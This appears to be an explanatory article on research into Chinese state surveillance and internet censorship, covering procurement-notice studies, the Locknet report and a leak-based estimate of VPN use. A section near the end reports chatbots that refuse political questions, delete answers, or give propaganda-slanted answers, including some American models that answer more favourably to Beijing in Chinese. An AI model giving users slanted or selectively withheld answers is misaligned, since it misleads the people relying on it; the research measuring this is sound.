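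Many notices are missing. Only 176 of the 76,375 came from Xinjiang, where surveillance was growing especially fast, and the authors thought officials had probably deleted some after news reports about them. Some provinces posted their purchases much more diligently than others, so a map of the notices partly reflects differences in record-keeping. The search also left out agencies whose main job is not monitoring the public.

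Other errors push the numbers up. The larger set can count a purchase several times, once for each stage of the bidding, and Batke and Ohlberg could not rule out a few duplicates in the smaller set. The keyword *ping'an*, part of the name of the "Safe Cities" program, also means "peaceful" and appears in many place names, so they used narrower terms where they could.

Duplicate notices cannot inflate the figure of 998 counties, because each county is counted only once, and missing notices make that figure too low. The reported growth of nearly 1,900 percent in surveillance notices between 2010 and 2019 is less certain, because more offices may have started posting their purchases online during those years. The methodology does not distinguish this from a real increase in buying.

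### The New York Times investigation and later research

The largest follow-up came in June 2022, when *The New York Times* published an investigation using more than 100,000 bidding documents that ChinaFile had collected and shared exclusively with the paper. ChinaFile's research had grown out of "State of Surveillance". One of the reporters, Muyi Xiao, had been ChinaFile's visuals editor from 2017 until early 2020. She then worked on the *Times*'s Visual Investigations team until 2025 and is now a senior fellow at ChinaFile, according to ChinaFile's *Muyi Xiao*.

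Qian, Xiao and colleagues (2022) reported in *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China’s Expanding Surveillance State* that police across the country chose camera sites where people eat, travel, shop and seek entertainment, as in Xiqiao. All 31 of mainland China's provinces and regions were using devices that collect identifying information from nearby phones. At least 25 had built databases of male DNA. A man passes his Y chromosome to his sons with few changes, so one sample can also help identify male relatives on his father's side.

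ChinaFile supplied the documents for the *Times* investigation, so the investigation does not independently confirm ChinaFile's findings. But the reporters checked some of the plans with the people involved. Police in Fuzhou had wanted a facial recognition camera in the lobby of a Days Inn, but the hotel's front desk manager told the *Times* that the camera there had no facial recognition and sent no video to the police. Marriott, the parent company of a Sheraton in the same city, confirmed that the local government had asked for surveillance footage in 2019.

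More recent research describes systems that combine more data. In *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting*, a March 2026 interview with the civil society organization CIVICUS, ASPI analyst Fergus Ryan said that operations centers in China known as City Brains use AI to process data from millions of cameras, drones and sensors to identify suspects, track vehicles and predict unrest. In Xinjiang, a police platform combines data from cameras, phone scanners and informants into risk scores, which can lead to detention before any crime. Another system, built by iFlyTek, analyzes evidence and recommends prison sentences.

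The 2020 description of disconnected local systems is therefore out of date, at least for places with such centers. But Ryan gave no figures for how often the predictions of unrest are right, and he said the system was "not perfectly omniscient".

Researchers still use government purchasing records to study these systems. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates conflict and security issues, examined the data centers behind surveillance in the Uyghur region in its report *Hardwired Repression* (2026). It found from government records that the authorities had digitized medical, educational, judicial and administrative systems there, and that signs of a person's ethnic identity could trigger surveillance. A 2024 contract for a vocational school run by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, the buyer in the Promega case, specified US technology, including processors.

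### "Message Control"

In December 2020 Batke and Ohlberg used the same method to study how officials monitor public opinion online. They searched notice titles and buyer names for terms related to public opinion and online commenting. According to ChinaFile's *Methodology*, the search returned 3,108 notices from January 2007 to August 2020, of which 1,271 announced a winner.

Propaganda departments were the most frequent buyers, followed by the police, but hospitals, courts, tax offices and universities also paid companies to track what people wrote about them. In Beijing, about 40 Party and government offices had each sought its own system. Some of the contractors belonged to state media groups, including *People's Daily* and the Xinhua news agency. ChinaFile's *Message Control* links this demand partly to a 2016 central directive for agencies at all levels to monitor and respond to public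 opinion. Officials also had a personal reason to buy, since complaints that reached Beijing could hurt their careers.

Few agencies had the power to delete posts. Others could ask a censorship office to do it, or try to bury criticism under other content. The traffic police in the city of Lanzhou planned to use software that would automatically reply to posts and upvote others to push negative ones out of sight.

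The Beijing High People's Court made the most extreme request in 2019. It sought 10,000 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, and 20,000 on other websites, all of which would appear to belong to people around the country. The system had to publish up to 5,000 posts an hour and support at least 700 commenters working at once. It would also grade the commenters, giving no points for recycled text and deducting six for words that hinted at paid commenting.

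The article calls this "the Beijing court's troll farm", but the notice shows only what the court requested. Rachel Stern, a law professor who studies the procurement notices of Chinese courts, called the scale unusual, so the court is not a good guide to the whole industry. Outside the dataset, Batke and Ohlberg also found a notice on a provincial website in which the police of Tieling, a small northeastern city, asked for thousands of accounts for commenting on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube.

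### Solo investigations, 2022 to 2024

From 2022 Batke published a series of investigations under her own name, often combining procurement notices with other sources. *The Police’s Strength Is Limited, but the People’s Strength Is Boundless*, published by ChinaFile in June 2024, is about volunteers who patrol streets, settle disputes and report on their neighbors under police direction. She used a wider range of sources for it than for the others: tenders, volunteers' social media videos, Party documents, software companies' websites and research by scholars of Chinese policing.

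The police in Guangdong claimed in 2022 that 670,000 people had joined nearly 200 "safety promotion" associations, more than three times the size of the province's regular police force. Batke found details of the work in tenders from Nancun, a township in Guangzhou. The local association had more than 40 tasks, including helping with murder cases. It also had to watch 24 "key persons" around the clock at sensitive times and persuade petitioners in Beijing to come home. The township spent more than 9 million renminbi on the association between 2020 and 2023.

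Nancun's spending is public because of a quirk in procurement rules, so it may not be typical. Batke also argued that volunteers help keep official crime figures low, because cases they settle may never reach the police register. She cited research showing that police already encouraged residents to avoid the emergency hotline, where calls counted toward local crime figures. Her explanation is plausible, but her sources do not measure how many cases volunteers keep out of the register.

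For *Holding Sway*, published in September 2023, Batke reviewed some 2,500 notices from the United Front Work Department, the Party body that tries to win over people and groups outside the Party. Foreign coverage of the department usually concerns its influence operations abroad. She found that it paid for roads, surveillance cameras at places of worship and, in one northeastern village, equipment for a winter amusement park. The notices show how much the department does inside China, but they are weaker evidence for the article's claim that it is "even busier at home", because covert work abroad is unlikely to appear on a domestic purchasing website.

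Batke had used a similar mix of sources in January 2022 for ChinaFile's *A Vast Network of ‘New Era Civilization Practice Centers’*, on local centers that combine social services with political teaching. She used Party directives to explain the plan, state media to describe the activities, and procurement notices to show that more than 300 localities and institutions had spent over 700 million renminbi on the centers in about three years. A month later, for ChinaFile's *In Xinjiang’s Tech Incubators, Innovation Is Inseparable from Repression*, she relied on two official innovation websites. One listed a makerspace for "geeks" alongside software to manage reports from officials assigned to live with ethnic minority families. She used the other, a register of science prizes, again for ChinaFile's *Participation in Xinjiang Surveillance Program Can Lead to Smoother Career Enhancement* (2022),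 on what officials gained from such home visits.

The smallest of these studies, ChinaFile's *Planting the Flag in Mosques and Monasteries* (December 2022), used eight notices, most of them for flags, flagpoles or books at religious sites in western China. Batke listed the buyer, year and price of each. One county in Ningxia had planned flagpoles at 225 sites but canceled the tender in 2021 because of faults in the bidding process. Her entry includes the cancellation but still lists nearly 4.7 million renminbi as the "final purchase amount". Another notice was for removing "Arab" and "Saudi" features from a mosque in Sichuan, and she could find no announcement that the purchase had gone through.

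## Studying internet censorship with Laura Edelson

Batke had learned from procurement notices which offices wanted to monitor the internet, but not how China blocks or removes what people read there. She studied that with Laura Edelson, an assistant professor of computer science at Northeastern University. Their report, *The Locknet*, appeared on June 30, 2025, after an 18-month investigation, according to ChinaFile's *How the Internet Works, and How China Censors It*.

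Edelson contributed the computer science, and Batke contributed the knowledge of Chinese governance and society, though they did not say who wrote which chapter. Together they interviewed experts, reviewed decades of academic research and news reports, and followed changes in Chinese policy. The report is mainly a synthesis, and most of its technical measurements come from other researchers.

The name "Locknet" refers to the locks on a canal, which can hold water back or let it through. Batke and Edelson preferred it to the familiar "Great Firewall", which covers only the blocking of traffic at the border. They also wanted to correct the idea that censors aim to block everything. In the studies they cite, between 3 and 25 percent of "sensitive" traffic crossed the border even when no one tried to evade the censors. Batke and Edelson called this "good enough" censorship, because a small obstacle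 discourages most people and a perfect system would cost far more.

### Platforms, the border and offline pressure

Most of what people in China read and write online never crosses the border, so the government makes companies censor it. In *II. Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson count a deletion as censorship only if the government has asked for it, formally or informally, and can punish a company that refuses. They treat the rest as ordinary content moderation. One worker at a major search engine told an interviewer that the phrase "concentration camp" was not sensitive by itself but became so alongside "Xinjiang". Software looks for posts with such combinations and either deletes them or sends them to a human reviewer.

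The government does not give companies a complete list of banned words. If it did, a company could excuse itself by pointing out that a word was not on the list. Companies therefore tend to delete too much when unsure, but they also want to keep posts that attract users. Research found that Weibo sometimes disobeyed directives for this reason. In 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, hired the Institute of Information Engineering at the Chinese Academy of Sciences to build a system that would post illegal material and test how platforms responded. Batke and Edelson learned of this from government purchasing records.

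To explain how China censors traffic that crosses its border, *III. Network-Level Censorship* follows an imaginary user in Shanghai, Xiaofang, who wants to read *The New York Times*. When she types "nytimes.com", her computer requests the website's numerical address from a nearby machine called a DNS resolver, which has to query a machine abroad. Equipment near the border sends a copy of that query to a device called a middlebox, which checks the name against a blocklist and replies with a false address. Because the middlebox is closer than the machine abroad, its reply arrives first, and the resolver ignores the real one. Xiaofang gets an error message or a dead page. The middlebox inspects only a copy, so it does not slow down other traffic.

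Researchers who tested 600 million domain names found that China blocked about one million websites this way. They could run the tests from abroad because the system treated incoming and outgoing traffic alike. Ali Zohaib, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Batke and Edelson that it no longer does so for the connections he studies, so tests from outside China may become less reliable.

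The third part is offline pressure. Users must register with their real names, and police may "invite" someone to tea, question them for hours and make them sign a confession or a promise before letting them go. Punishments can be much harsher, and one programmer had to pay more than a million renminbi for using a VPN. But most people who break the rules suffer nothing, and in *I. Meatspace* Batke and Edelson compare the rules to American speed limits. Drivers often go slightly too fast but rarely at twice the limit, and the police can choose whom to stop.

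Batke and Edelson also argue that the Party ultimately wants censorship to shape what people know and think. Influential studies held that Chinese censors mainly want to prevent protests and other collective action, which Batke and Edelson see as only a short-term aim. They point to the growth of covert censorship, such as Weibo's practice of hiding a post from everyone but its author, and to efforts to erase the 1989 Tiananmen massacre from memory. These practices fit their explanation, but they would also help to prevent protests. Batke's 2017 warning against inferring Chinese leaders' motives from the results of their policies applies here too.

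### Effects outside China

The system affects some people who have never been to China. Players of the online game Marvel Rivals cannot type "free Tibet" or "Taiwan is a country" in its chat, wherever they are. The border equipment can also disrupt connections between two other countries. As *V. The Locknet Leaks Out* explains, a request from Malaysia for a South Korean website may pass through China, where a middlebox sends back a false address. A resolver in Malaysia may then store that address and give it to other users.

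In other cases, a foreign company or institution makes the choice. Over about a dozen years, China's Ministry of Public Security asked Google to remove 412 YouTube videos, often about corruption or senior officials, and Google removed more than 200. China blocks YouTube, so these removals affected only viewers outside the censored network. Microsoft's search engine Bing has also withheld search results and suggestions from users outside China, but Batke and Edelson could not tell whether Microsoft intended this or whether software made for China had affected other countries by accident.

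### Censored language models

Batke and Edelson describe two stages at which a Chinese company can censor a chatbot. While building the chatbot's language model, the company can limit the training data or train the model to give approved answers. Once people are using the chatbot, a separate filter can check the questions and answers for banned words and end the conversation. Batke and Edelson call this filter a "post-training" mechanism, but AI researchers normally use that term for later rounds of training, which are part of the first stage.

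People who download the model and run it outside China don't get the live filter, because it runs on the company's own service, but they still get whatever the company trained into the model.

The report's evidence on chatbots is second-hand. Batke and Edelson cite the software company Qihoo 360, which combines a live filter with human reviewers, and researchers who called a May 2025 update of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek the most strictly controlled version so far. They also mention that a DeepSeek chatbot sometimes gives an answer and deletes it seconds later. These examples show that companies censor chatbots, but not how often.

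According to the report's *Executive Summary*, international companies are building censored models into products that people use around the world. Batke and Edelson give one example, a test of software from the American chip company Nvidia. The test was first described in *China Chatbot*, a newsletter by Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project. Colville questioned DeepSeek-R1 through a trial version of Nvidia's NIM software, and the model repeated Chinese state positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. The China Media Project (2025) found no sign that Nvidia had retrained the model. Nvidia declined to comment, but according to its product information, such changes are up to the developers who use the software.

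The Nvidia test shows that one company passed on the model apparently unchanged, which only weakly supports Batke and Edelson's remark that many users, including companies, "don't seem to care" whether a chatbot favors the Party. Nvidia offered DeepSeek-R1 under the model's own name, so its business customers knew which model they were choosing, though people using those customers' apps might not. The same China Media Project article describes companies that tried to remove the bias. The American company Perplexity retrained the model with data on 300 topics that China censors. Its free version then gave more nuanced answers in English, but its answers in Chinese hardly changed. This is better evidence than the Nvidia test that the bias is hard to remove.

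Later studies provide the measurements that the report lacked. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, each in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the others refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. The difference was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology alone cannot explain the gap. They cautioned that their study does not prove regulation caused the refusals.

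The models also differ from one another, as Batke and Edelson had expected. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), the Chinese model GLM-Z1 answered all 32 sensitive questions accurately in English, so it clearly had the information, but it refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese. Another Chinese model, Qwen, answered the questions in Chinese, but 94 percent of its answers had a propaganda slant, which a count of refusals would mostly miss.

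In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only the country in a request and found that Chinese models refused much more often when it was China. They also found that refusals depended more on whether a request could help people organize than on whether it criticized the government. The models even resisted helping with peaceful rallies in support of the government. This fits the older theory about collective action, which Batke and Edelson considered too narrow, but the models also refused some criticism that involved no organizing. The gap between China and other countries appeared in models that anyone can download, which suggests that some of the censorship is built into the models. However, Liu and colleagues could not separate the effect of training from that of live filters.

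Official Chinese views reach users abroad through American models as well as Chinese ones. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026), Osmonbekov reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

### Internet standards and privacy

The report also warns about the future of the rules computers use to exchange data. In 2018 the Chinese company Huawei proposed a new set called New IP. The internet now keeps different kinds of information in separate layers. One layer identifies the device, another identifies the destination, and another carries the content. New IP would have combined the first two and given the network access to some information about the content.

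This could make networks more efficient. If a neighborhood is watching the same match, a broadcaster could send one copy to a local cell tower, which would pass it to everyone. But censors could also read the labels on the outside of the data without spending time and money opening it. In a 2020 report, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates internet addresses, found that New IP could threaten privacy and doubted that it would make networks much more efficient. Others replied that the proposal was unfinished and that the American-led internet had often failed to protect privacy too.

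New IP failed, but parts of it survive in a proposal called IPv6+. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute stopped work on IPv6+ in 2022. In China, Huawei and the state-owned carrier China Unicom already use it in some networks for banks, hospitals, schools and mines, and a 2023 government directive called for more than 1,000 compatible networks within two years. Batke and Edelson add that networks Huawei has built in Uganda, Rwanda and South Africa will use it too.

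Batke and Edelson give no example of a government using IPv6+ to censor anyone. In *VI. The Future of the Locknet*, they acknowledge that outsiders can hardly tell whether it already helps with censorship in China. The labels are also useful only while data stays on IPv6+ networks. Their evidence shows a new capacity for surveillance, which a government could use later. They took their findings to the Internet Engineering Task Force, one of the bodies that set internet standards. In their slides for the meeting, *The Locknet*, they described information control as "a design requirement" of China's domestic internet.

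### The Geedge leak and the number of VPN users

China's border controls matter much less if people in the country can easily get around them. In *IV. Evading the Locknet*, a chapter of the 2025 report, Batke and Edelson quoted estimates from 2015 and 2018 that about 30 percent of China's internet users used circumvention tools, and one from 2022 of about 3 percent. They warned that such estimates often came from small samples or online surveys, or had no published method. If use did fall, a crackdown that began in 2017 could explain it. Lantern, a foreign provider, had more than four million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later.

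A leak then gave them traffic data. On September 11, 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of internal material from Geedge Networks and a related laboratory became public, according to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*. Geedge is a Chinese company that builds censorship and surveillance systems for China and for governments abroad. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall. The laboratory belongs to the Institute of Information Engineering, which the internet regulator had hired in 2020 to test platforms. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) also used the leak in *Geedge Cases*, where they compared 6.9 million domain names from it with the lists researchers normally use to measure censorship.

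*Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) uses weekly reports that Geedge wrote from January to July 2023 while monitoring internet traffic in Xinjiang. The leak includes reports for two of the region's three large carriers, China Mobile and China Unicom, but not for China Telecom. Geedge recorded how much traffic crossed the region's borders and how many internet addresses connected to certain foreign apps, most of which China blocked.

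Geedge did not count VPN users, so Batke and Edelson estimated the number. On an average day, about 154,000 addresses connected to the listed apps, but the same address could appear under several apps. To avoid counting anyone twice, Batke and Edelson used only the app with the most addresses, Google, which had about 48,000. They assumed that the missing carrier would roughly double this and rounded up to a minimum of 100,000 people, or 0.4 percent of a population of 25 million. Their upper limit was the share of traffic to or from foreign countries, which averaged just over 4 percent. They concluded that the share of people using VPNs was in the low single digits.

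The 4 percent figure is a share of traffic, so it does not set an upper limit on the share of people who use VPNs. If a fifth of the population sent a fifth of its traffic abroad through VPNs, and everyone used the same amount of data, foreign traffic would still be only 4 percent of the total. The figure is also an average, so it is not the "absolute maximum" even for traffic. The share must have been higher in some weeks, although it never reached 6 percent.

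The minimum is also uncertain. Google's 48,000 addresses each exchanged about 1.7 megabytes a day, less than it takes to run a search, and Batke and Edelson thought that most of the connections had failed. Some people in this group may have briefly got past the censors without a VPN, so the number with a working VPN could be far below 48,000.

Other errors push the estimate down. Geedge could see which app someone was using through a state-approved VPN, because the authorities can monitor those. An unapproved VPN hides the destination, so its users are missing from the app counts. Internet addresses are also a poor measure of the number of people. A whole household often shares one, although Batke and Edelson noted that one person may use several.

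Even if all 154,000 addresses belonged to different people, doubling them would give 308,000, or about 1.2 percent of the population. This suggests that only a small share of people used the listed apps in a way that Geedge could see. It is weak evidence about the use of unapproved VPNs, which are the ones that get around the censors. "Low single digits" is a reasonable guess, but the data do not establish a firm upper or lower limit.

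The article also contains an arithmetic mistake. The listed apps usually made up less than 1 percent of foreign traffic, which was about 4 percent of the total. That makes them less than 0.04 percent of all traffic, not the 0.004 percent that Batke and Edelson printed. Their figure for WhatsApp at its busiest, just over 2 percent of foreign traffic and 0.1 percent of the total, is about right. The mistake does not affect their estimate of VPN users.

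Xinjiang is an unusual place to measure this. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, wrote that people there probably censor themselves far more than people elsewhere, which "significantly limits the applicability of the findings" (HRIC, 2026). The authorities in Xinjiang have punished people just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson had anticipated the objection in their article, arguing that online censorship worked in largely the same way across China in 2023, so only fear would make Xinjiang different, and that even a rate two or three times Xinjiang's would probably still be in single digits.

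That holds if the rate in Xinjiang is 3 percent or less. Tripling a rate of 4 percent gives 12 percent, and Batke and Edelson gave no data to show that the rest of China differs by a factor of only two or three. Their own 2025 report also weakens the claim that censorship was the same everywhere, because they wrote that people in Xinjiang might be unable to reach services available elsewhere and that Henan Province had added its own layer of blocking in 2023.

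One event in the data does support them. In late May and early June 2023, WhatsApp use on China Unicom in Xinjiang suddenly grew by several orders of magnitude, then fell again. Batke and Edelson did not know why, but suggested that a new circumvention tool or a technical change had briefly let people get around the block. If so, many people were willing to use a banned app despite the risk, and blocking had done more than fear to keep them off it. That would make Xinjiang a better guide to the rest of the country than HRIC allowed.

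ChinaFile republished the article on June 2, 2026 as "Leaked Documents Show the Success of China's VPN Crackdown", according to ChinaFile's *Global Public Policy Institute* (2026). Seven months of data from 2023 cannot by themselves establish the crackdown's success, because they include nothing from before it began in 2017. The data also predate a stricter, coordinated campaign against VPNs that users reported in April 2026, according to Chinascope's *Documents on China’s Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use*.
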